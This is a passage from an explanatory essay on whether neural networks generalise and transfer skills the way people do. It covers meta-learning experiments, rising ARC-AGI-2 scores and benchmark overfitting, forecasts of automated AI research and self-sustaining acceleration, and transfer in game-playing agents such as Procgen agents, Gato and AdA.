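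This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions, directions within 120° of a given one make up about 94% of all directions. The network had to generalise only to the remaining 6%. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°, which covers more than 99% of directions. More encouragingly, networks trained within 45°, less than 1% of all directions, already did better on the far side than a method that could only pick the closest direction from the training region. They were not accurate there, but they had learned something that extended beyond their training tasks.

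All these tasks have much in common, since each is a weighted sum. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified transformer, that varied tasks speed up learning when they share structure. When they share none, training takes as long as it would with a single task. Much of the dispute about broad training is therefore about how much structure different kinds of work share. An optimist would say that accounts, procurement and grant applications all involve reading instructions, forming a guess, checking it and noticing mistakes. A sceptic could accept this and still think that most of the difficulty of a job lies in what is specific to that job, and regression experiments cannot settle which of them is right.

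### Matching people at recombination

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had run the "jump twice" experiments, later tried meta-learning on the same kind of problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they invented a small language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" means three copies of whatever comes before it, so "dax fep" is three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue and then red. Lake and Baroni showed 25 people 14 examples and asked them to carry out 10 new instructions. People gave exactly the right row 80.7% of the time.

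The network was a standard transformer with no special machinery for handling symbols. It had about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It trained on 100,000 exercises, each with its own randomly generated vocabulary and rules. These exercises did not include the language in the human test, and the weights stayed fixed during the test.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 80.7% | 82.4% |
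| Right answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers in proportion to the probability it gave them. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer each time, it got everything right.

The scores of 82.4% and 80.7% are close partly by design, so the match with people is less striking than it looks in the table. The researchers trained the network ten times and reported the run that followed the rules most consistently. They also mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them, because they wanted the network to model human behaviour and not just answer correctly.

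Lake and Baroni's results on older tests are better evidence about learning, because no human answers went into the training. On the test with "jump", a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the answers wrong. Meta-learning, in which the meanings of words kept changing during training, reduced the error rate to 0.22%. The sceptics' first premise was that current training does not produce reusable parts, but a change of training was enough to produce at least this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that nothing in the network's design guarantees the ability, and Lake and Baroni would agree, since they attribute it to the training.

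On some of the same benchmarks, the method's error rate was 100% when the right answer was longer than those in training, and when the test used any of three types of sentence with a new and more complex structure. The network had learned to handle new words by practising with them, but it had not practised with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni say that meta-learning works when a new exercise resembles the practice exercises, even if its question differs from its examples. It does not by itself prepare a network for a new kind of exercise. Their network did cope with longer answers in the invented language, where the practice had been more varied, so better exercises might remove some of these failures too.

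*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* extends the result to a different experiment, in which a meta-trained network combined colours and animals in ways its examples had not covered. Like people, the network did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together.

### From designed exercises to ordinary text

A lot of ordinary text works like a series of learning exercises, though nobody writes it for that purpose. A novel introduces characters the reader has never met, a manual may define a term on its second page and use it on the fortieth, and a firm's ledger has its own abbreviations. A network that learns these things from the earlier part of a document will predict the later part better, so pretraining rewards some in-context learning. This does not settle whether predicting human text also teaches a network to think like the people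 who wrote it.

It is hard to know how much variety this provides. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or count them, and that text datasets contain few passages laid out as examples followed by a question. They suggest their results may mean that a model can learn, in context, many language tasks quite unlike its training text. Developers can also provide the exercises deliberately through reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did for AdA, an agent that practised on a huge variety of simulated games.

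Expectations of how developers would get to a general learner have changed. In a dialogue that Habryka published in 2023, Cotra said that around 2019 and 2020 she had seen a more intense meta-learning stage as one of several possible routes to very capable AI. By 2023 she thought of language models plus a good deal of tinkering as the default. She also thought in-context learning was still "pretty bad" and not improving much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the participant who expected advanced AI soonest, replied that he would bet GPT-4 was much better at it than GPT-3. Neither could point to a good measurement, and the models they were discussing are now several generations old.

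### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution looks a lot like meta-learning, because a slow process (selection over many generations) shapes a fast one (learning within a lifetime). Defenders of broad training see pretraining as another such slow process, and in-context learning as the fast one it shapes.

If pretraining stands in for evolution, comparing its trillions of words with what a child hears makes little sense, and the definition of a human-like digital mind rightly counts only new experience.

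The main objection is that evolution and pretraining pass on very different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding up to 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list one by one. Nothing a person learns about invoices gets into their genes either. Evolution passes on a compact plan for growing a brain that can learn, along with some inborn tendencies.

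Pretraining passes on all of a network's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much as the human genome. With that much room, training can reduce the network's errors by storing more facts and ready-made skills, and may never need to improve how the network learns.

The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues offer some support for this objection. A smaller transformer switched to the general method at between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, well below the threshold for the larger one. A penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, also lowered the threshold, though the networks became less accurate. Both results fit the idea that a network is more likely to generalise when it has less room to memorise. They also suggest that a bigger network may need more varied training, although widening the network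 beyond a certain size had no further effect on the threshold.

A defender can reply that stored knowledge is not a defect, since the accountant's copy also starts with decades of it. The objection matters only if a network's reasoning fails where its knowledge runs out. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) claim that this was true of the reasoning models of 2025. They say that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, and that researchers still need a way to separate the two.

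### The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2

Optimists also point out that networks keep doing things that sceptics said they could not do. The best example is ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that François Chollet and his colleagues released in 2025 to test how well a system copes with new problems.

Each problem is a visual puzzle. The system sees usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. It then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule but requires only basic notions such as objects, shapes and counting. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who tried it.

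In May 2025, the creators of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% on it. By the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported much higher scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, lists a combination of three frontier models that scored higher still. The most recent figure is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

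| System | Reported | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | late 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | late 2025 | 54% | about $30 |
| Combination of three frontier models | early 2026 | 72.9% | $38.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | – |

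These scores are not strictly comparable. The contest used a fully private set of puzzles, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on another set, which could have leaked because it has passed through the developers' servers. OpenAI reported the last figure itself. Still, OpenAI's table lists four other recent models at about 90% or above, including three from its competitor Anthropic, so the rise does not depend on one model.

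A rise from 3% to 95% in sixteen months could mean that models have become good general learners, or that developers have trained them for this sort of puzzle. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles, and this clearly helps. NVARC's pipeline produced 103,000 artificial puzzles for training.

ARC Prize believes that models have overfitted to both ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the testers mentioned neither ARC nor colours in their instructions, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the benchmark's colours for those numbers. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training,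 though ARC Prize says it does not know how much this helps.

Another reason for caution is that very small networks can score well on ARC-AGI-1 without any general ability. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million weights that got 45%, and another with only 76,000 weights, trained from scratch on each puzzle separately, that got 20%. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% on the public puzzles for a network with 75 million weights trained only on ARC data. None of these networks could, for example, write an email.

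However, the small networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the 7-million-weight network scored 8% and Cognizant's about 17%. Narrow training on a small scale evidently does not get a system to 95%, though a frontier developer could do far more of it. ARC Prize credits reasoning models with real progress, saying they can adapt to tasks further from their training, provided that the training covered the broader subject.

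The two explanations are less opposed than they seem. Practising on many grid puzzles, each with its own rule, is a form of meta-learning, and a model trained this way does work out new rules from about three examples. The score is therefore good evidence that networks can do this, but much weaker evidence that the same models could do it in a field where they had no such practice, which Lake and Baroni's network could not.

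A newer kind of test might separate the explanations, but the harness makes the first comparison hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 7.8% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two general-purpose settings raised its ARC-AGI-3 score to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% on the standard harness.

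The track record also over-represents work that is easy to train for. Chollet and colleagues think that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if pretraining covers the relevant knowledge and the answer can be checked. Benchmarks usually have checkable answers, because otherwise nobody could score them. Negotiations and psychotherapy mostly don't, and few people record them. Beating many benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in a job with neither recordings nor a quick check. However, sceptics chose puzzles like these because they expected them to be hard for networks, and the networks' success should make sceptics less confident in their next such prediction.

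### A former sceptic's reasons

Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the writer Sarah Constantin. In April 2023 she wrote that she was not worried about advanced AI, mainly because she doubted that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdraws that argument in *Rethinking AI* and now expects the industry to eventually create minds that are intelligent in every sense that people are.

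Constantin's reasons are about the AI industry and have little to do with experiments on generalisation. She had thought of AI research as a cliquish field where departing from the usual methods would end a career, and had assumed that nobody would pay for difficult projects such as robots trained by AI. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. She concluded that she had underrated incentives. Even if most people in an industry are unimaginative, she now thought, somebody with a halfway credible plan for a better method will get the chance to try it if there is enough money in building the most powerful system.

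This argument would hold even if broad training failed. It supports the view that somebody will eventually build a human-like digital mind, perhaps by a method that few people are working on today, but it doesn't indicate when. A sceptic who thinks such a mind requires a new discovery could accept all of it.

Constantin still has some of her old doubts. She thinks that people and other mammals have a kind of agency, or pursuit of goals, that she does not fully understand and that the models of the time lacked. She also doubts that a system could master the physical world from digital data alone, because papers and manuals leave out too much of what an experimenter needs to know. She is willing to bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without some test on cells or other biological material outside a living animal, however good software becomes at predicting protein shapes.

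## The case that AI can have large effects without human-like transfer

AI could have very large effects even if the sceptics are right that a network that does accounts well will never learn procurement as fast as a digital copy of an accountant would. Developers can choose which work to train AI for, and a system that designed excellent medicines would matter a great deal even if it could do nothing else. AI research is the most important case, because a system that was good at it could help build better systems for other work.

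Ajeya Cotra made this argument in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka published. Neither she nor Ege Erdil expected networks to get much better at transfer within a few years. This was one of Erdil's main reasons for thinking that AI would not greatly speed up the economy or its own development. Cotra thought AI could probably still speed up AI research if developers trained it directly on machine-learning engineering until it was very good at that work. She thought weak in-context learning would mean more work for developers but would not stop them.

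Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model directly on the engineering work of AI research.
2. The model relies on knowledge it stored in training, so it has less to learn on each new project.
3. Its harness keeps notes, which partly make up for weights that do not change.
4. Research speeds up and produces better models, which speed it up further.
5. The research eventually turns up a better way of learning, perhaps one as efficient as a person's.

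Only the last step would produce a human-like digital mind, and a good deal could change before anyone got that far.

### Direct training on engineering

AI research suits direct training because much of it is code. Public repositories contain the work itself, whereas a book about negotiation contains only advice. A computer can also check whether a program runs and whether a change raised a score.

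The results so far are strong. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, with a 50% success rate. That is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

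Models perform less evenly on other parts of the job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models generally beat people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

### What agents did with an open research question

All these tests come with a definite goal, but a researcher also has to decide what to try and when to give up on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent received each paper's central question but not its findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to specialised chips and the open web. The original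 authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

One question was whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights that a developer could adjust and combine. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data makes a certain kind of model less accurate, but not when the data has changed harmlessly.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The people running the experiment still had to patch a bug in the harness. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts.

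Both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality project, the agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having got some positive results from the first method. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on small tests and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for could not work. The reviewer called this a fallacy, since the failure of a few attempts does not show that every attempt would fail.

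Stored knowledge clearly helped at the start. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents struggled when those hypotheses failed and they needed new ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in Habryka's dialogue that models need not avoid mistakes if they can notice them and recover. These agents did recover well from crashed machines, but they were poor at recovering from bad research plans.

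The evidence on notes is also mixed. A bug reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent had to resume the project from its files. Kirgis and colleagues found no matching difference in the quality of the papers, so written files seem to preserve the state of a project reasonably well. But both agents gradually lost track of their instructions, including how long to explore and how many pages to write. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which frontier models kept notes on what they learned from a complex board game but were no better at it after 30 attempts. As with Patel's saxophone students, written notes seem to pass on facts better than skill.

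Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. A second run of the alarm project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, failed in similar ways, though that agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. The experiment did not cover GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, or Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited.

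Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that progress may not depend on open-ended research. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, an agent that is very bad at choosing research questions could still speed it up.

### How much work the laboratories have handed over

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher and hopes to have one by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It says it has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People decide what needs doing, and several agents work on limited pieces of it at the same time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail Kirgis and colleagues'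 test.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that each of the company's engineers was adding roughly eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both companies are describing their own products, and outsiders cannot easily check these claims. The claims are good evidence that the companies have delegated a lot of work to AI, but weaker evidence of how much faster the research has become.

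Making one part of a project much faster can speed up the whole project far less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take five days.

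Workers surveyed directly about AI's effect on their productivity give widely varying answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's own staff, which they think is very likely too high. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers using AI tools in early 2025 worked more slowly. The trend since then is clearly upwards, but self-reports are an unreliable measure of its size.

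### Whether faster research would keep accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains are large enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or computing power. This is a demanding condition because research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

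(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency rises when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and they put the third number at 6.5. The middle number therefore has to be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must add at least 15% to research effort.

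With the third number at 6.5, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At 15% a point, that roughly doubles the research effort, which is just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If those 16 points made research four times as productive, as the Anthropic survey suggests, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have to make research roughly ten times as productive.

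This estimate is very rough because it combines the index score of one model with a survey about another, Claude Mythos Preview. The true figure may be lower, because staff probably overstate their gains and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing power. If the gain were twofold, the top figure from METR's survey, each point would add only about 4%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

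Progress need not slow down if AI falls short of the threshold. Companies keep adding chips and staff, and AI that made their research only 50% faster would still make later systems arrive sooner. The third position requires no more than this, although some of its supporters expect much more.

An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, training will still need at least half the original computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and less with designing new kinds of network, where testing an idea takes more.

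Their model supports Cotra on one important point. The loop depends only on "narrow" capabilities, the ones that help to improve algorithms, and not on skills such as procurement. AI research could therefore accelerate without human-like transfer, even if AI's usefulness in most other jobs hardly changed.

### Would success in AI research carry over to everything else?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would not produce systems that are good at real-world tasks, or at least not quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed imagines automated researchers in an isolated data centre, improving their successors against one benchmark after another. He thinks the scores would rise, but the systems would still be bad at running a company or designing a weapon that works in a real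 war, because they would never have practised.

Reed does not think better sample efficiency would solve this, because most jobs, like psychotherapy and closed-door negotiation, leave hardly any step-by-step records. A system that can learn a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing if it has no examples. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and suggests that most other work is in that position today.

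Reed also does not expect simulations to fill the gap, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic without access to real ones. He notes that even in programming, where checking is relatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. He also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so some of the information a business needs does not exist until it starts selling.

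This is a good argument against a data centre mastering every job in isolation. But the accountant's digital copy also lacks the firm's procurement records, and it learns on the job. A network that learned as efficiently could do the same, and every copy of it could then use what one copy had learned.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how narrow progress might lead to such a learner. A system optimising only for benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates its weights during use, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. They do not estimate how likely this is.

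Reed anticipates something like this reply, and doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. He is right that they would need variety, but they may not need examples of every job. The transformer was designed for machine translation, but it also works for images, proteins and computer code. A laboratory could also set aside a few hundred unfamiliar tasks and measure how much experience each new method needed to learn them. But a method could win by suiting those tasks, much as models seem to have overfitted to ARC-AGI, and then do badly in procurement, where it can take months to find out that a decision was wrong.

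Even if Reed is right, AI could have very large effects. He expects systems to acquire other skills as companies use them across the economy, and he doubts the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. His disagreement with people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities inside the laboratory is mainly about how fast change will happen and whether outsiders would see it coming.

### The step that depends on transfer

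Direct training, supported by stored knowledge and notes, can cover the engineering without much transfer. It is harder to train a model directly to discover a better way of learning. Developers can give a model endless practice at making code faster, but there are few past examples of fundamentally new learning methods, and it may take a long time to find out whether one works. A system would have to carry its skill from problems with a clear score to a problem without one, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at that step.

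There may be ways around this. AlphaEvolve found its faster matrix multiplication by testing huge numbers of proposals, and a similar search might find a learning method if each test took little enough compute. Developers might also train research judgement directly, using scores from AI reviewers. The reviewing agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never recommended accepting a draft, but it saw no good papers, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise one or simply rejects everything.

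Human researchers could also make the discovery. If agents do the engineering, researchers can test more of their own ideas, as far as their computing power allows. They might then find a better learning method years earlier, even if the agents never get better at transfer.

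## Transfer between games in agents trained to play

Transfer is easier to test with games than with procurement, where results come slowly and nobody knows how much a model has already read about the subject. Games give results quickly, and a researcher who trains an agent from scratch on 40 of them knows exactly what it has practised and for how long. The researcher can then give it a 41st game and compare its score with a human beginner's.

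In 2023 the forecaster Ege Erdil agreed that he would probably change his views substantially if, by 2025, he saw a system transfer its skills far outside its training and become decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a similar standard proposed by the games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues. They want an AI to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours.

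How much a success shows depends on how new the game is:

- New levels keep a game's rules, controls and goal but change the layout. Frostbite with the floes in different places is an example, and the accountant's equivalent is next month's books.
- A new game of a known genre has its own artwork, details and perhaps controls, but rewards familiar skills. Frogger, in which the player hops across a river on floating logs, is like this for someone who knows Frostbite. An accountant who moves to a firm with different software faces a similar change.
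- A new genre needs skills that none of the training games exercised. A text adventure would be a new genre for a Frostbite player, as procurement is for the accountant.

The boundaries are blurry, because games of different genres may still share a camera, a menu or the keys for walking. But a human-like digital mind would have to cope with new genres, and most of the experiments below test something easier.

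### Small changes to one game

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in *Schema Networks*, eight years before Blüml and colleagues used altered versions of Frostbite and Pong. They trained agents on the bat-and-ball game Breakout and then changed the layout. In one version the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Another had a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third had a block of bricks that jumped somewhere else whenever the ball hit it. The last had no bricks, just three balls to keep in the air. The ball moved the same way in every version, so these changes are closest to new levels.

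The study compared two kinds of agent. A3C, then a leading method of reinforcement learning, trains a network to choose a good action for whatever is on the screen. A Schema Network instead learns small rules of cause and effect, for instance that a ball hitting a brick earns a point, and plans by working backwards from the points it could score. Neither agent was trained on the altered versions.

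| Version of Breakout | A3C, with information about objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Jumping target | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the ordinary game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. It is harder to say how badly A3C failed, because Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on ordinary Breakout. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth as many as Blüml and colleagues' agents, and may not have played the ordinary game well either.

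A second experiment is fairer, since both agents trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of some colours earned a point and others lost one, and during training the colours were mixed at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points and A3C 1.6, although both varied a lot. A3C showed no preference for the good side, so it had probably not learned that colour determined the reward. The experiment is a way to test the sceptics' complaint that networks learn correlations rather than causes.

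However, the Schema Network relied on a separate vision system to divide the screen into objects, and its method assumed a world with no randomness. The general idea of working from objects now has more support than this particular design. In the experiments by Blüml and colleagues, the agent that worked from a list of objects was also among those whose performance fell least.

### Early attempts to carry skill between games

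Training one network on several games in turn causes catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's progressive networks, from 2016, avoided this by freezing the network's weights after the first game and adding a second network for the next game, with connections that let it use what the first had computed. In the Atari experiments, training on one game often helped with another but sometimes hindered it.

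This design protects old skills, but the number of connections grows faster than the number of games. Each new network needs connections to all the earlier ones, so 10 games require 45 sets and 100 games require 4,950. A progressive network also has to train on each new game before it can play it. When Kansky and colleagues moved one from ordinary Breakout to the version with a wall, it took a long time to learn even this variant.

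OpenAI's Retro Contest of 2018 set the easier task of transferring to new levels within one series of games. Entrants trained agents on some levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, and OpenAI tested the agents on others. The games had few levels, all made by hand. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents struggled to generalise from so few training levels and that progress was hard to measure.

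### Procgen and the generalisation gap

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI solved the shortage by having programs make the levels. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple games, each with an almost unlimited supply of levels that differ in layout, artwork and enemy positions. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones. The generalisation gap is its average score on the training levels minus its average score on the new ones.

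To compare games, they rescale the scores:

normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum is what an agent achieves if it trains without being able to see the screen, and the maximum is roughly the best possible score. In BigFish, the player is a small fish that grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a bigger one. On the easy setting the minimum is 1 and the maximum 40. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 levels. With PPO, a standard method, an agent averaged 9.2 on those levels and 3.7 on new ones:

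training levels: (9.2 − 1) / (40 − 1) ≈ 0.21

new levels: (3.7 − 1) / (40 − 1) ≈ 0.07

gap ≈ 0.21 − 0.07 = 0.14

The agent therefore kept only about a third of its normalised score. Raileanu and Fergus thought part of the problem was that PPO used one network both to choose actions and to predict future points, since the easiest way to predict points is often to memorise details of a particular level. Their own method, IDAAC, uses separate networks for the two jobs. The same calculation gives these results for two of the games:

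| Game | Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | PPO | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| BigFish | IDAAC | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| StarPilot, a shooter | PPO | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| StarPilot, a shooter | IDAAC | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

A better training method can evidently close much of the gap without new data, but a small gap is only good if the scores are high. In Heist, the player has to find coloured keys in a maze to reach a gem. An agent that couldn't see the screen would score 3.5, which is the minimum used for normalisation and so counts as zero. PPO averaged 2.5 on new levels, and the best of the seven methods compared averaged 3.5.

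In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) recommends comparing every score with random play. His Heist agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, against 3.15 for random play. With longer training, they reached 6.94 on the 200 training mazes, where random play earns 3.54, but did no better on new ones.

The result can also depend on how the agent picks its moves. On new levels of Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents scored about five times as much as random play when they chose actions in proportion to the network's probabilities, but about half as much as random play when they always took the most probable action. A measured failure to generalise may therefore partly be a side effect of the test, although his agents had less training than is usual for Procgen, so their probabilities were probably less settled.

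Larger networks generalised better, and variety in training also helped a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues found that some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap closed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier study of CoinRun, one of the 16 games, reports substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000. Similarly, networks in the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues needed thousands of tasks before they stopped memorising.

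Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as they do in Atari games. The agents played the first several levels competently, but when the order was randomised, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Some of the famous Atari scores may be due in large part to this kind of memorisation.

Researchers still use Procgen, usually with small networks trained from scratch, but it only tests agents on new levels of a game they trained on. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that all the levels of a Procgen game share the same dynamics and rewards. An agent could do as well on new BigFish levels as on its training levels and still learn nothing that helps it play Heist.

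### One network for many games

Like DQN, many well-known systems learn each game separately. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but learned each one from scratch.

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an attempt to make one network do many kinds of task. *Scaling False Peaks* (Henney, 2022) describes it as having 1.2 billion weights and being trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, holding conversations, captioning images and controlling a robot. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, said, "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" Henney replied that adding more tasks might only produce a system that can do more tasks. He observed that people can usually play a new game reasonably well after hearing the rules and playing it once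 or twice.

DeepMind also tested Gato on tasks outside its training, after showing it a limited number of demonstrations. These results bear on whether Gato can generalise, which its long list of trained tasks cannot settle. Pretraining helped with some of the new tasks, such as a simulated robot assembly task. But it hurt on the Atari game Boxing, where a network trained from scratch learned better from the same demonstrations. DeepMind's researchers suspected that Boxing looked too different from everything else Gato had seen.

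Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer, from the same year, gave a more encouraging result. A decision transformer treats play as text prediction. It trains on records of what was on the screen, what the player did and how many points followed. At test time, the user asks for a high score and the network predicts the actions that would go with one. Luo and colleagues note that this method can only select behaviour found in the records. Pretraining on 41 Atari games helped Google's network learn five others from a small amount of recorded play. However, the five included Pong and Space Invaders, which have close relatives among the Atari games, so this was mostly transfer to new games of known genres. Together, the two projects suggest that pretraining helps when the new game resembles the old ones and can hurt when it doesn't, though a handful of games is limited evidence.

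Both systems needed further training on each new game, but AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, did not. It acted in a simulated 3D world where touching one object with another could transform them, according to rules that changed from task to task and were often hidden. AdA had several attempts at each task and could improve between them only through in-context learning. After training on billions of generated tasks, it could experiment on new hand-designed tasks until it found the hidden rule, and then use it. On many of these tasks, it improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players.

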